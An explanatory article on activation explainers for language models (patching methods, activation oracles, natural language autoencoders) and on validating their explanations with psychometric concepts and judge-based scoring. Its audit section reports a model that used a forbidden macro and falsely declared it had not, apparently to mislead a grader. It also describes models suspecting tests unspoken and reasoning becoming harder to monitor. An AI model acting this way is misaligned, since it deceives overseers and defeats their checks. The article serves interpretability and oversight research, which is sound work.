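# Validating Models That Explain Neural Activations in Natural Language

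## What activation explainers are and why their output needs checking

An activation explainer is a language model that takes in some of the internal numbers of another language model and describes in English what those numbers contain. Researchers call the model under study the target model, and most explainers start out as copies of it. Interest in explainers comes largely from AI safety, because a model can work something out without writing it down, and the people who test models before release would like to know what it worked out. But explainers, like other language models, write plausible English whether or not they have evidence for what they say, so a reader can't tell from the prose whether a convincing explanation is a correct reading of the target or a guess.

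### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position by adding a result computed from that vector and the ones at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

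An activation here means the vector at one layer and one token position. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 40 layers therefore yields 4,000 activations, and a researcher could ask for an explanation of any of them. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the activation at the fiftieth token can depend only on the first fifty tokens. This is why a researcher can sensibly ask what a model had already selected before it wrote the second line of a poem.

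Activation explainers can be compared with two older tools for reading activations, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read one property from activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from a few thousand reviews with known labels, fits the classifier, and tests it on new reviews. Each property needs its own probe. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers don't need to choose the properties in advance, but they do have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, generally by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

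Both tools apply simple operations to the activation, so they have little room to add information that isn't there. Anthropic, summarising research on explainers that answer questions, counts this as part of the tools' appeal, because a simple method is more likely to extract a meaning only where the activation already holds it. Explainers can use the full range of English, but they lose some of this protection against added information.

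### Patching an activation into a prompt

Some explainers need no training. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) both rely on patching. The researcher takes an activation from the target model and inserts it while the model processes a second prompt, either in place of a token's embedding (the vector the model starts from for that token) or at an intermediate layer. The second prompt contains a placeholder for the activation and wording meant to elicit a description of it. The model then continues the text, and this continuation is the explanation.

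Patching works unevenly, but its successes suggest that models have some native capacity to put their own activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) treated Patchscopes as the untrained version of their own explainer and found that it performed close to chance on seven text-classification tasks. They suspected that sensitivity to prompt format explained much of this, so the result probably understates what patching can do. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an unmodified copy of the model an activation from deep in the network in place of a token embedding. The copy produced nonsense because it had never received such a vector there.

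### Training a model to answer questions

The obvious remedy is to train the copy. In 2024 Pan and colleagues built a dataset for answering open-ended questions about activations, a task they named LatentQA. Each item starts from a synthetic conversation in which a system prompt (an instruction given before the conversation) tells the assistant how to behave, for instance to talk like a pirate. The researchers run the target model on the conversation and collect activations from part of it. A language model that can see the system prompt writes the answers to questions about the assistant's behaviour. The explainer then learns, by supervised fine-tuning, to produce the same answers from the activations and the question alone. In one item the conversation is about logical paradoxes in quantum mechanics, the question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is by presenting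 such paradoxes.

Karvonen and colleagues widened this recipe into what they call an activation oracle, an explainer that should answer more or less any question about any activation from its target. The input is a prompt containing the number of the layer, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question in plain English such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activations to the vectors at the placeholders:

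$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is the activation from the target and $h_i$ is the vector the oracle already has at placeholder $i$. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ before adding it, which puts activations of very different sizes on the same scale. It also lets researchers feed in vectors other than plain activations, such as the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning.

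The training set has about a million examples of three types. The first is the system-prompt data of Pan and colleagues. The second recasts seven existing classification datasets as yes/no questions, such as questions about the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. The third needs no labels. The oracle receives activations from one to twenty consecutive tokens and predicts up to twenty tokens that came just before or just after. These never overlap with the tokens that supplied the activations, so reading off the input tokens doesn't help. The activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target's layers. Training takes little compute by the field's standards. An oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, took ten hours to train on a single H100 processor.

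An activation explainer responds in free text and nearly always gives an answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong instead of expressing uncertainty, which they were not trained to do. The wording of the question can add to the problem by supplying a cue to build an answer around. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked their own oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but irrelevant account of why people choose memorable brand names.

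A subtler problem is that an oracle can give a true answer that misreports what the target model has inferred. Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several facts about a user but has never combined them to infer that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics could make that inference itself and answer "Irish". Even if the user is Irish, the answer would be false as a report of the target's conclusions. The training described above would not discourage this error, because its correct answers come from the surrounding text and not from independent knowledge of what the activation contains.

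### Natural language autoencoders

Supervised training of this sort works only where somebody already knows a right answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this requirement by using the activation itself as the right answer. Its verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and its reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried a good deal of information about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-documented version, and Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design.

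The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target. The researchers give it a fixed prompt to describe a vector. They replace the embedding of a special token in the prompt with the activation, scaled by a fixed factor. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages totaling under 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target cut off at layer $l$, where the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) converts the reconstructor's vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

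Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

In this formula $h$ is an activation from a large body of text, rescaled to length one, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor builds from that description. Because a raw squared distance means little by itself, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

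$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

The denominator is the squared error from ignoring the description and guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$ every time. An NLA that does no better than this has an FVE of 0, and one that recovers the activations perfectly has an FVE of 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that the NLA's squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the mean. FVE scores the explanation as a whole and doesn't measure whether any particular sentence in it is true.

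Training from scratch fails because an unmodified model can't read a deep activation in the place of a token embedding, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut text snippets off at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

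The verbalizer is first trained to imitate summaries containing Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about another model. Claude Opus 4.5 was given the text but not the activation, and the prompt told it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs under topic headings, persists through all later training. It is harder to tell whether the verbalizer also keeps guessing in the same way.

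Next comes reinforcement learning. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, since it has a description as input and the true activation as target. The verbalizer can't, because its only influence on the loss is through the words it happens to sample, and no gradient passes back through a choice of words. The researchers therefore treat each description as an action and reward it according to how well the reconstructor does with it:

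$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2$$

Training for the open models uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of descriptions of the same activation and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Both halves of the NLA update in parallel on every batch, and the FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

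The reward does not depend on whether the text is readable English, so a verbalizer and a reconstructor could in principle settle on a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs did decay into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To keep the text readable, the researchers use a KL penalty as well as the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and penalties of this type normally discourage a model from drifting away from how an earlier version of it would write. The penalty does not directly make the explanations more truthful.

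### Right theme, wrong detail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and ran the verbalizer on the activation at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The explanation described humorous, childlike verse about an animal and a carrot, and repeatedly gave "rabbit" as the word to come. The model's second line did end in "rabbit", a word that does not appear in the first line.

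The same explanation also misquotes the line as having the carrot grabbed and eaten "quick". It includes three things that are not in the prompt: the header "Foolish poetry!", a request for help with rhymes, and another line of verse, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, uses the white jacket as its example of an error.

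A confabulation is a fluent, specific statement by an explainer that has no support in what it claims to describe. The word comes from neurology, where it refers to false memories that patients produce without intending to deceive, and it implies no such intention here either. Confabulations often fit the topic of the text. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA produced an explanation stating that the text cites the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text did not mention the annals, but they are real and such a text could be expected to cite them, so a reader who saw only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

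Anyone can catch these errors by looking at the prompt. They are common enough that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise scepticism about any single factual claim, and they raise doubts about claims that nobody can look up. Suppose a verbalizer writes an explanation with two equally fluent sentences, one about a white jacket and one about the target model suspecting a trap. Checking the prompt shows that the first is false, but it can't show whether the model suspected a trap.

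### Audits and monitors

Anthropic has nonetheless used NLAs, chiefly in its audits of models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Korean or Arabic. Across five such transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations referred to the eventual language long before the model began writing in it. In the Russian case, the references began before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint of Russian in the prompt. This pattern led them to suspect faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched for them.

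This is about the strongest corroboration possible, because the explanation led to a file that somebody could open. Other audit findings lack such evidence. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the auditors examined a training task that forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The NLA explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned a grader. Anyone can see the macro and the false declaration, but the only evidence for the motive comes from the explanations. In other explanations from audits, the model seems to suspect that it is being tested, though its output never says so.

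In May 2026 Anthropic said it reads explanations for their themes and seeks independent corroboration before fully trusting a finding. It also considered NLAs to require too much compute to monitor a model at large scale during training, since the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. By December its interpretability team had made it a research priority to monitor models for misalignment (aims or conduct that their developers did not want) that the models don't put into words. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly.

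This is urgent because monitoring has so far depended heavily on reading what models write while they reason, and there are now doubts about that method. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The less overseers can learn from what a model writes, the more they have to rely on tools that read its activations, whether probes or explainers.

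### What it would mean for an explanation to be valid

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they use test scores to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. The study of how to do this well is called psychometrics. Its central lesson is that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test itself, so nobody can say whether a test is valid without first stating what they want to conclude from it. For example, if a pupil who is still learning English scores badly on an arithmetic test made up of English word problems, the score is decent evidence that the pupil can't yet solve word problems in English, but poor evidence that the pupil can't multiply.

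The same goes for an NLA. Its output might be good evidence that a text concerns Korean history but poor evidence that the text cites a particular chronicle. We would need separate evidence to know whether the output supports the conclusion that a model meant to deceive its grader.

Psychometrics has names for these kinds of evidence, which the arithmetic test can illustrate. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, so a pupil who takes the test on Monday and again on Thursday should score about the same. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same property, such as the written test and a teacher's oral one. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not track properties it isn't meant to measure. The newly arrived pupil's scores lack it because they depend on how well the pupil knows English. Method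 variance is variation in scores caused by the way of measuring rather than the property, as when some pupils do well on any multiple-choice test.

Finally, a criterion is a trusted, independent answer against which to check the measurement. For arithmetic, a teacher can watch the pupil work out the change in a shop. An explainer's claims about the prompt can be checked against the prompt itself. Its claims about what the target model believed or intended usually have no criterion, unless researchers put the belief there themselves.

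## Deciding what an explanation is supposed to be true of

Validation starts with stating the claim under test because, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Stating the claim takes some care for an explainer, because readers can draw several inferences from even one plain English sentence about an activation.

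### Four readings of one sentence

The sentence "The user is a Russian speaker" simplifies what NLA explanations suggested during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, when the model was about to answer an English prompt in Russian.

The sentence could be a claim about the input text. In that case, it is true if the prompt states or implies that the user speaks Russian, which anyone can check by reading the prompt. In the audit, the explanations began to mention Russian before the first plausible hint, the word "vodka", so the claim was false at that point.

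An explanation could instead be a claim about the information in the activation. To test the claim that the user speaks Russian, for example, a researcher could train a probe on activations from conversations with Russian speakers and with other people, then apply it to the activation in question. The result may not match the prompt, because the activation may lack a detail that is in the prompt or carry a guess that the prompt doesn't support.

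If the sentence is a claim about processing, it means that the model has inferred that the user speaks Russian and is using that inference to produce its reply. A probe can't show this, because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers would have to alter the part of the activation that carries the information and see whether the reply goes back to English. Even if it did, the claim about the user would still be doubtful, because the auditors found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. The model may have learned only to detect text translated from Russian and answer in the original language, without inferring anything about the user.

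Finally, the sentence could be a prediction about what the model would do if the input changed. Suppose a researcher swaps "vodka" for "whisky", or adds a line in which the user claims to speak only English. If the model is adapting to the user's language, the added line should make a Russian reply less likely. If it is reacting to traces of translation, the line might have no effect. This test requires running the model many times but doesn't require access to activations.

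The same sentence can be true under one of these readings and false under another. A grader who checked it against the prompt would have marked it as a confabulation and discarded the lead that the auditors followed to the faulty training data.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes between truths about the input, the hidden state and the whole computation. Under its strict definition, a claim is true of the hidden state only if it is true of every computation that could have produced the same activation vector. If a Russian speaker's conversation and a Ukrainian speaker's happened to produce identical activations, the activation could show that the user speaks an East Slavic language but not which one. Many true claims about plans will fail this standard, because other activations can also carry information that affects the model's later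 behaviour.

The definition also helps show where explainers could be useful. Someone who reads both the activation and the transcript can outperform someone who reads only the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript leaves open. Denamganaï's example is a secret that researchers trained into a model and that never comes up in the conversation. An explainer that does well on claims about the text may be accurate, but this does not yet show that it is worth using.

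### True accounts and informative ones

Even with the reading fixed, an activation has many true descriptions. Denamganaï treats truth as a relation $R$ between activations and accounts, where an account is any text offered as a description. The pair $(h, c)$ belongs to $R$ when account $c$ is true of activation $h$. This gives two sets:

$$A(h) = \{c : (h,c) \in R\}, \qquad E(c) = \{h : (h,c) \in R\}$$

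The first set contains every account that is true of $h$, and the second contains every activation that $c$ is true of. A probability distribution over accounts would be a poor substitute for $R$, because it would not distinguish the case where several accounts are all true from the case where only one is true and nobody knows which.

If an account is true, so is everything that follows from it. "The text concerns Korean court records" implies "the text concerns Korea", which implies "the model is processing text". That last account is true of every activation, so an explainer that produced nothing else would never make a mistake. To separate such accounts from useful ones, Denamganaï defines informativeness by how few activations an account fits:

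$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c), \qquad \mu(c) = \Pr_{h \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[h \in E(c)\right]$$

Here $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations in some collection $\mathcal{D}$ that the account is true of. An account that fits all of them scores zero. With logarithms to base 2, one that fits 1 activation in 1,024 scores 10 bits. Suppose that "the text concerns Korean court records" is such an account, and that a quarter of the activations it fits come from texts that cite the annals of the Joseon dynasty. Adding the citation then raises the score to 12 bits. But a good explanation is the most informative of the true accounts. In the case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, the text did not cite the annals, so adding the citation would make the account more informative but false.

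Accuracy figures mean little without a measure of how specific the claims were. Anthropic's advice to trust themes over details is sensible, but themes should be right more often simply because they fit more activations.

The measure rewards rarity, but a rare fact, such as one about punctuation, may be useless. It also depends on the collection, since "the model suspects a trap" might be rare in ordinary conversations but common in a set of safety tests. A researcher can estimate $\mu(c)$ for a claim about the text by checking the claim against a sample of other texts. But estimating it for a claim about beliefs or plans requires knowing which activations the claim is true of, which is what the explainer was supposed to determine.

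### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists have argued for seventy years about how to validate a measure when no adequate criterion exists. Cronbach and Meehl, writing about this problem, used "construct" to mean an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers postulate to explain test performance. In their view, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers derive predictions from this network and check them.

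In their main example, a test is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores are almost unrelated to social class, career aims and values, which makes it hard to argue that the test really measures academic ambition.

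When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the experiment, and the result alone doesn't show which. This is a problem for explainers because theories of how language models work internally are still underdeveloped. If an explainer attributes a belief to a model and the model doesn't act on it, the explainer may have made the belief up, or the model may hold the belief without acting on it.

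Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* described validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores and the actions based on it. Messick used "score" broadly enough to cover qualitative summaries, even computerised verbal reports, so an NLA explanation qualifies. The two main threats to validity are that a measure is too narrow and misses part of the construct, or too broad and picks up something irrelevant. NLAs face both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained each NLA on a single layer, so when an explanation doesn't mention a belief, that is weak evidence that the belief is absent. A verbalizer that adds its own guesses makes the measure too broad.

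Messick's concept of validity covers the actions people take, so the same explanation can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A wrong explanation does little harm if it is only used to search a training set for mistranslated examples, but clearing a model for release because deception did not appear in any explanation would need much better evidence.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected much of this as too complicated. For them, a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They argued that researchers should therefore study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies this condition to language models that answer psychological questionnaires. A model can agree that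 it worries about the future, but human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body under threat, and nobody has established these in current models. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a real psychological phenomenon.

The choice of view affects how one judges the Russian case. The discovery of the faulty training examples is excellent evidence by Cronbach and Meehl's standard, because the interpretation led to a prediction about files that nobody had yet examined. The recurring references to Russian were probably enough to justify the search by Messick's standard, even if they left questions about the model unanswered. Neither point would satisfy Borsboom and colleagues, whose conditions require that the model really represents the user's language and that a change in this representation changes what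 the explainer writes.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the three views for tests of abilities such as reasoning and prefers the network view. Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as particular places or addition.

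This is a reason to use the causal standard selectively for explainers. Researchers can alter an activation directly, which no psychologist can do with a student's anxiety, and many of an explainer's claims are narrow. Researchers can look for and change what is described by a claim like "The next line will end in 'rabbit'", so they should test it causally rather than rely on correlations. A claim like "The model suspects a trap" is much harder to define precisely, and for now the best support for it is probably a network of predictions.

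### Identifying without describing

NLAs raise a further problem because their training rewards reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. In the paper's hypothetical example, an explanation lists the apologetic words that trigger a state, such as "sorry", and then interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor can locate the vector from the list alone, deleting the interpretation doesn't lower the score. Replacing the interpretation with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness whose description lets the police identify a suspect but doesn't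 establish what the suspect did.

An intervention can refute a claim about what a state does, and a reconstruction score offers no comparable test. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the original answer, the swap should have made no difference.

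This is right about the score, but the bad-news example is a limiting case, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. Two activations might both come from texts full of apologies, one where the model is about to break bad news and another where it is copying out somebody's letter. If this difference shows up in the vectors, the verbalizer earns more reward for words that distinguish them than for a list of apologetic words. So training can favour some mention of what the model is doing.

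Training doesn't necessarily favour a true explanation. If the verbalizer always wrote "estimating the reader's social class" when the model was about to break bad news, and the reconstructor learned this pattern, the score would be just as good. Denamganaï draws the same lesson from the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a signal means whatever the two players have settled on. The warm start and the KL penalty help keep an NLA's words near their ordinary meanings, but they don't check whether those words are true of the activation. Denamganaï adds that the training objective doesn't require an explanation to rule out a false account of the same activation. In tests on one released NLA, the explanations were far better at identifying activations than at separating true accounts from false ones.

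The argument doesn't carry over directly to activation oracles, because their training rewards correct answers rather than reconstruction. But as the case of the Irish user showed, a correct answer can still misreport what the model has concluded.

Experiments show that the descriptive words in an NLA explanation can affect the model's output when the explanation is used to steer it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation of the rhyming couplet, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another experiment, they changed an explanation to say that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and steering with that difference also changed the model's output.

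Šekrst and Geld accept these results but attribute the evidence to the steering, not the reconstruction score. With the new word, the reconstructor produced an activation in a different region of activation space, and only the model's behaviour showed what that region does. This seems correct, but it also weakens their objection, because the reconstructor makes the missing behavioural test easy to set up. Šekrst and Geld propose running this test on a sample of explanations. If editing a clause doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score doesn't support that clause. If the activation does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

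Steering can't test every word of an explanation. The state behind the "rewarded" explanation might be a belief about rewards, a record of the task instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect in all three cases. Šekrst and Geld therefore want NLA reports to put the identifying and describing parts in separate fields, and to mark untested descriptions as hypotheses. This will sometimes mean splitting a phrase. In "plans to end the line with 'rabbit'", "rabbit" helps identify the activation, while "plans" is a claim about what the model is doing.

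## Turning free text into scores that repeat

Researchers must turn explanations into numbers before they can average or compare them. They usually do this with a judge, a language model that grades what the explainer wrote. The score then depends on the judge, the question and the sampling as well as on the activation, so validation includes measuring how much the score changes when researchers repeat the same test.

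### Splitting an explanation into claims

Many NLA explanations mix true and false statements, which a single grade would hide, so the first step is to split each explanation into atomic claims, each asserting one thing. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, have a judge compare each claim with the source text up to the token that supplied the activation. A claim is supported if the text states or implies it, contradicted if the text is incompatible with it, and unsupported if the text leaves it open. In one example, the source identifies Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, so that claim is contradicted. A claim that he chose the stage name at school would be unsupported.

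Lek and colleagues don't label predictions about later text or claims about hidden computation, because these can't be checked against the source. The claim that the carrot couplet's next line will end in "rabbit" would therefore get no label. Their labels measure only how well an explanation describes the input, so the score omits the claims about plans and beliefs that make explainers interesting.

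The simplest summary is the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported, but that share depends on how finely the judge splits the text. If a sentence names a king, a rebellion and a year, and only the year is wrong, the judge could count one false claim, or two true claims and one false one. Lek and colleagues also report the share of the explanation's tokens that the failed claims occupy. For an NLA they trained on Gemma-3-12B, 78% of claims failed, but those claims occupied only 44% of the tokens.

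Vague claims are more often true, so the judge should also record how specific each claim is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 distinguish between claims about themes, claims that name entities, and claims that give details such as quotations. Suppose that 90% of an explainer's thematic claims are true, but only 30% of its detailed claims are. If it makes equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 60%. If four in five of its claims are thematic, its accuracy rises to 78%, although it is no better at either kind.

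Lek and colleagues require their judge to quote the source whenever it labels a claim supported or contradicted. The rule is sensible, but a program should check that the quotations appear in the source. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) asked three language models to classify 55 papers and quote the evidence for each classification. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the papers.

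### Three judges and a near-identical text

Lek and colleagues grade an explanation's accuracy, usefulness and writing separately, because it can do well on one and badly on another. They use the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges and give each one different material. The source-support judge gets the source and the explanation. The utility judge gets the explanation and a question with a list of possible answers. It doesn't get the source, because it could then answer from that, and a worthless explanation would score well. The writing judge gets only the explanation and counts defects such as unclear wording, repetition and contradictions. The explanation about Jonn Hart gives him several different real names, so the source-support judge flags the invented names and the writing judge flags the conflict between them.

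The utility judge's questions cover twelve properties of the source, including its topic, sentiment and tense. The judge must also pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates and predict whether the target model answered a request, refused it or asked for clarification. A judge that knows only the topic can easily answer many of these questions. To test whether an explanation contains more than the topic, Lek and colleagues compare it with a hard negative, the explanation of a very similar text with a different correct answer.

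Their example is the pair "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question "Who lent the book?" The hard-negative separation is

$$S = \log \frac{p_J(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p_J(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer for the first text, $z_{\text{matched}}$ is the explanation of that text, $z_{\text{hard}}$ is the explanation of the other one, and $p_J$ is the probability that the judge gives to the answer. If both explanations mention only that somebody lent a book, the judge has no reason to treat them differently and $S$ is zero. If the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.9 with the first explanation and 0.1 with the second, $S$ is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

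This score has two parts. With no explanation the judge is at chance, so "Alice" starts at 0.5. The rise to 0.9 under the right explanation contributes 0.59, and the fall to 0.1 under the wrong one contributes 1.61. Lek and colleagues found that most of the separation in their NLAs came from the second part. This is partly because, with two options, the first part can't exceed 0.69 and the second has no upper limit. A few cases in which the judge is nearly certain can therefore dominate the average, so the two parts are worth examining separately.

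### Open answers, forced choices and probabilities

With activation oracles, researchers also have to decide what form the answer should take. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares several forms on target models that had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. When four oracles answered in free text, they named the secret word between 22% and 43% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 53% and 65% when the researchers instead took the word that each oracle gave the highest probability, out of 20 possible words.

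Nearly all the wrong open answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles output "secret", "password", "yes" or sometimes nothing. These generic answers take probability from the right one, and a forced choice removes them. Prompting an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not help. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B output "100" almost every time.

A forced choice requires a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal won't have. It also produces an answer even when the activation holds nothing relevant. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found both the benefit and the problem. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The model nearly always recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo then gave an oracle the activations from 16 of these responses, taken where the model was writing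 its recommendation, so the correct reading was "walk". The oracle gave that reading in 2 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

The second question looks far better, but when Jo also asked it about activations from unrelated prompts on philosophy, recipes and code, the oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 usable cases. An answer of "drive" is therefore weak evidence, while "walk" is informative because it goes against the oracle's default.

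A default answer can also make an oracle look worse than it is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of tests called AObench and reported that oracles for Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and chance is 0.5. The score here was the gap between the oracle's raw scores for "Yes" and "No".

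Accuracy and AUC can differ widely. For example, an oracle might give "Yes" a probability of 0.4 for every sycophantic response and 0.1 for every other response. Its answer is always "No", so its accuracy on a balanced test is 0.50, but its AUC is 1 because every sycophantic response gets a higher probability than every other response. AUC is the better measure of whether the oracle's output separates the two groups. Acting on the answers still requires a cut-off, and choosing one takes labelled examples.

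The order of the options can also affect the score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed and averaging the two score differences.

### What to vary

To measure reliability, researchers score the same activations repeatedly and compare the variance between activations with the variance between repeated scores of one activation. A common summary is the intraclass correlation:

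$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 0.6 means that 40% of the variance comes from repeating the measurement. The figure covers only what changed between repetitions, so a thorough study of an explainer would vary six things:

- Sampling, because a verbalizer can describe the same activation differently each time. Torrielli and colleagues drew twenty answers per question, though ten gave nearly the same results. Agreement among the samples is also a sign that an answer is right.
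- The wording of the question. Scores of the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained moved by about 10 percentage points when "Why did the assistant answer with this?" became a yes/no question about ethical concern.
- Token position, including how many positions the explainer receives. On a task about why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, Bauer and colleagues' judge gave the original oracle 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50.
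- The layer. Torrielli and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3.6-27B found the secret word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the target and 41% from three quarters of the way.
- The training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Bauer and colleagues repeated training with three seeds for several of their comparisons. *SAEExplainer* (2026), about a model trained to describe sparse autoencoder features, reports standard deviations of 1 to 2 points in its main scores across four seeds.
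- The judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 repeated gradings of the same answers by two models, with ICCs of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

A new sample, wording, seed or judge shouldn't change what an explainer reports about an activation, so any change they cause counts as error. But a change between layers or positions may be correct, because they can hold different information. Each claim should therefore state the layer and position, as in "at this layer, on this token, the activation carries the secret word".

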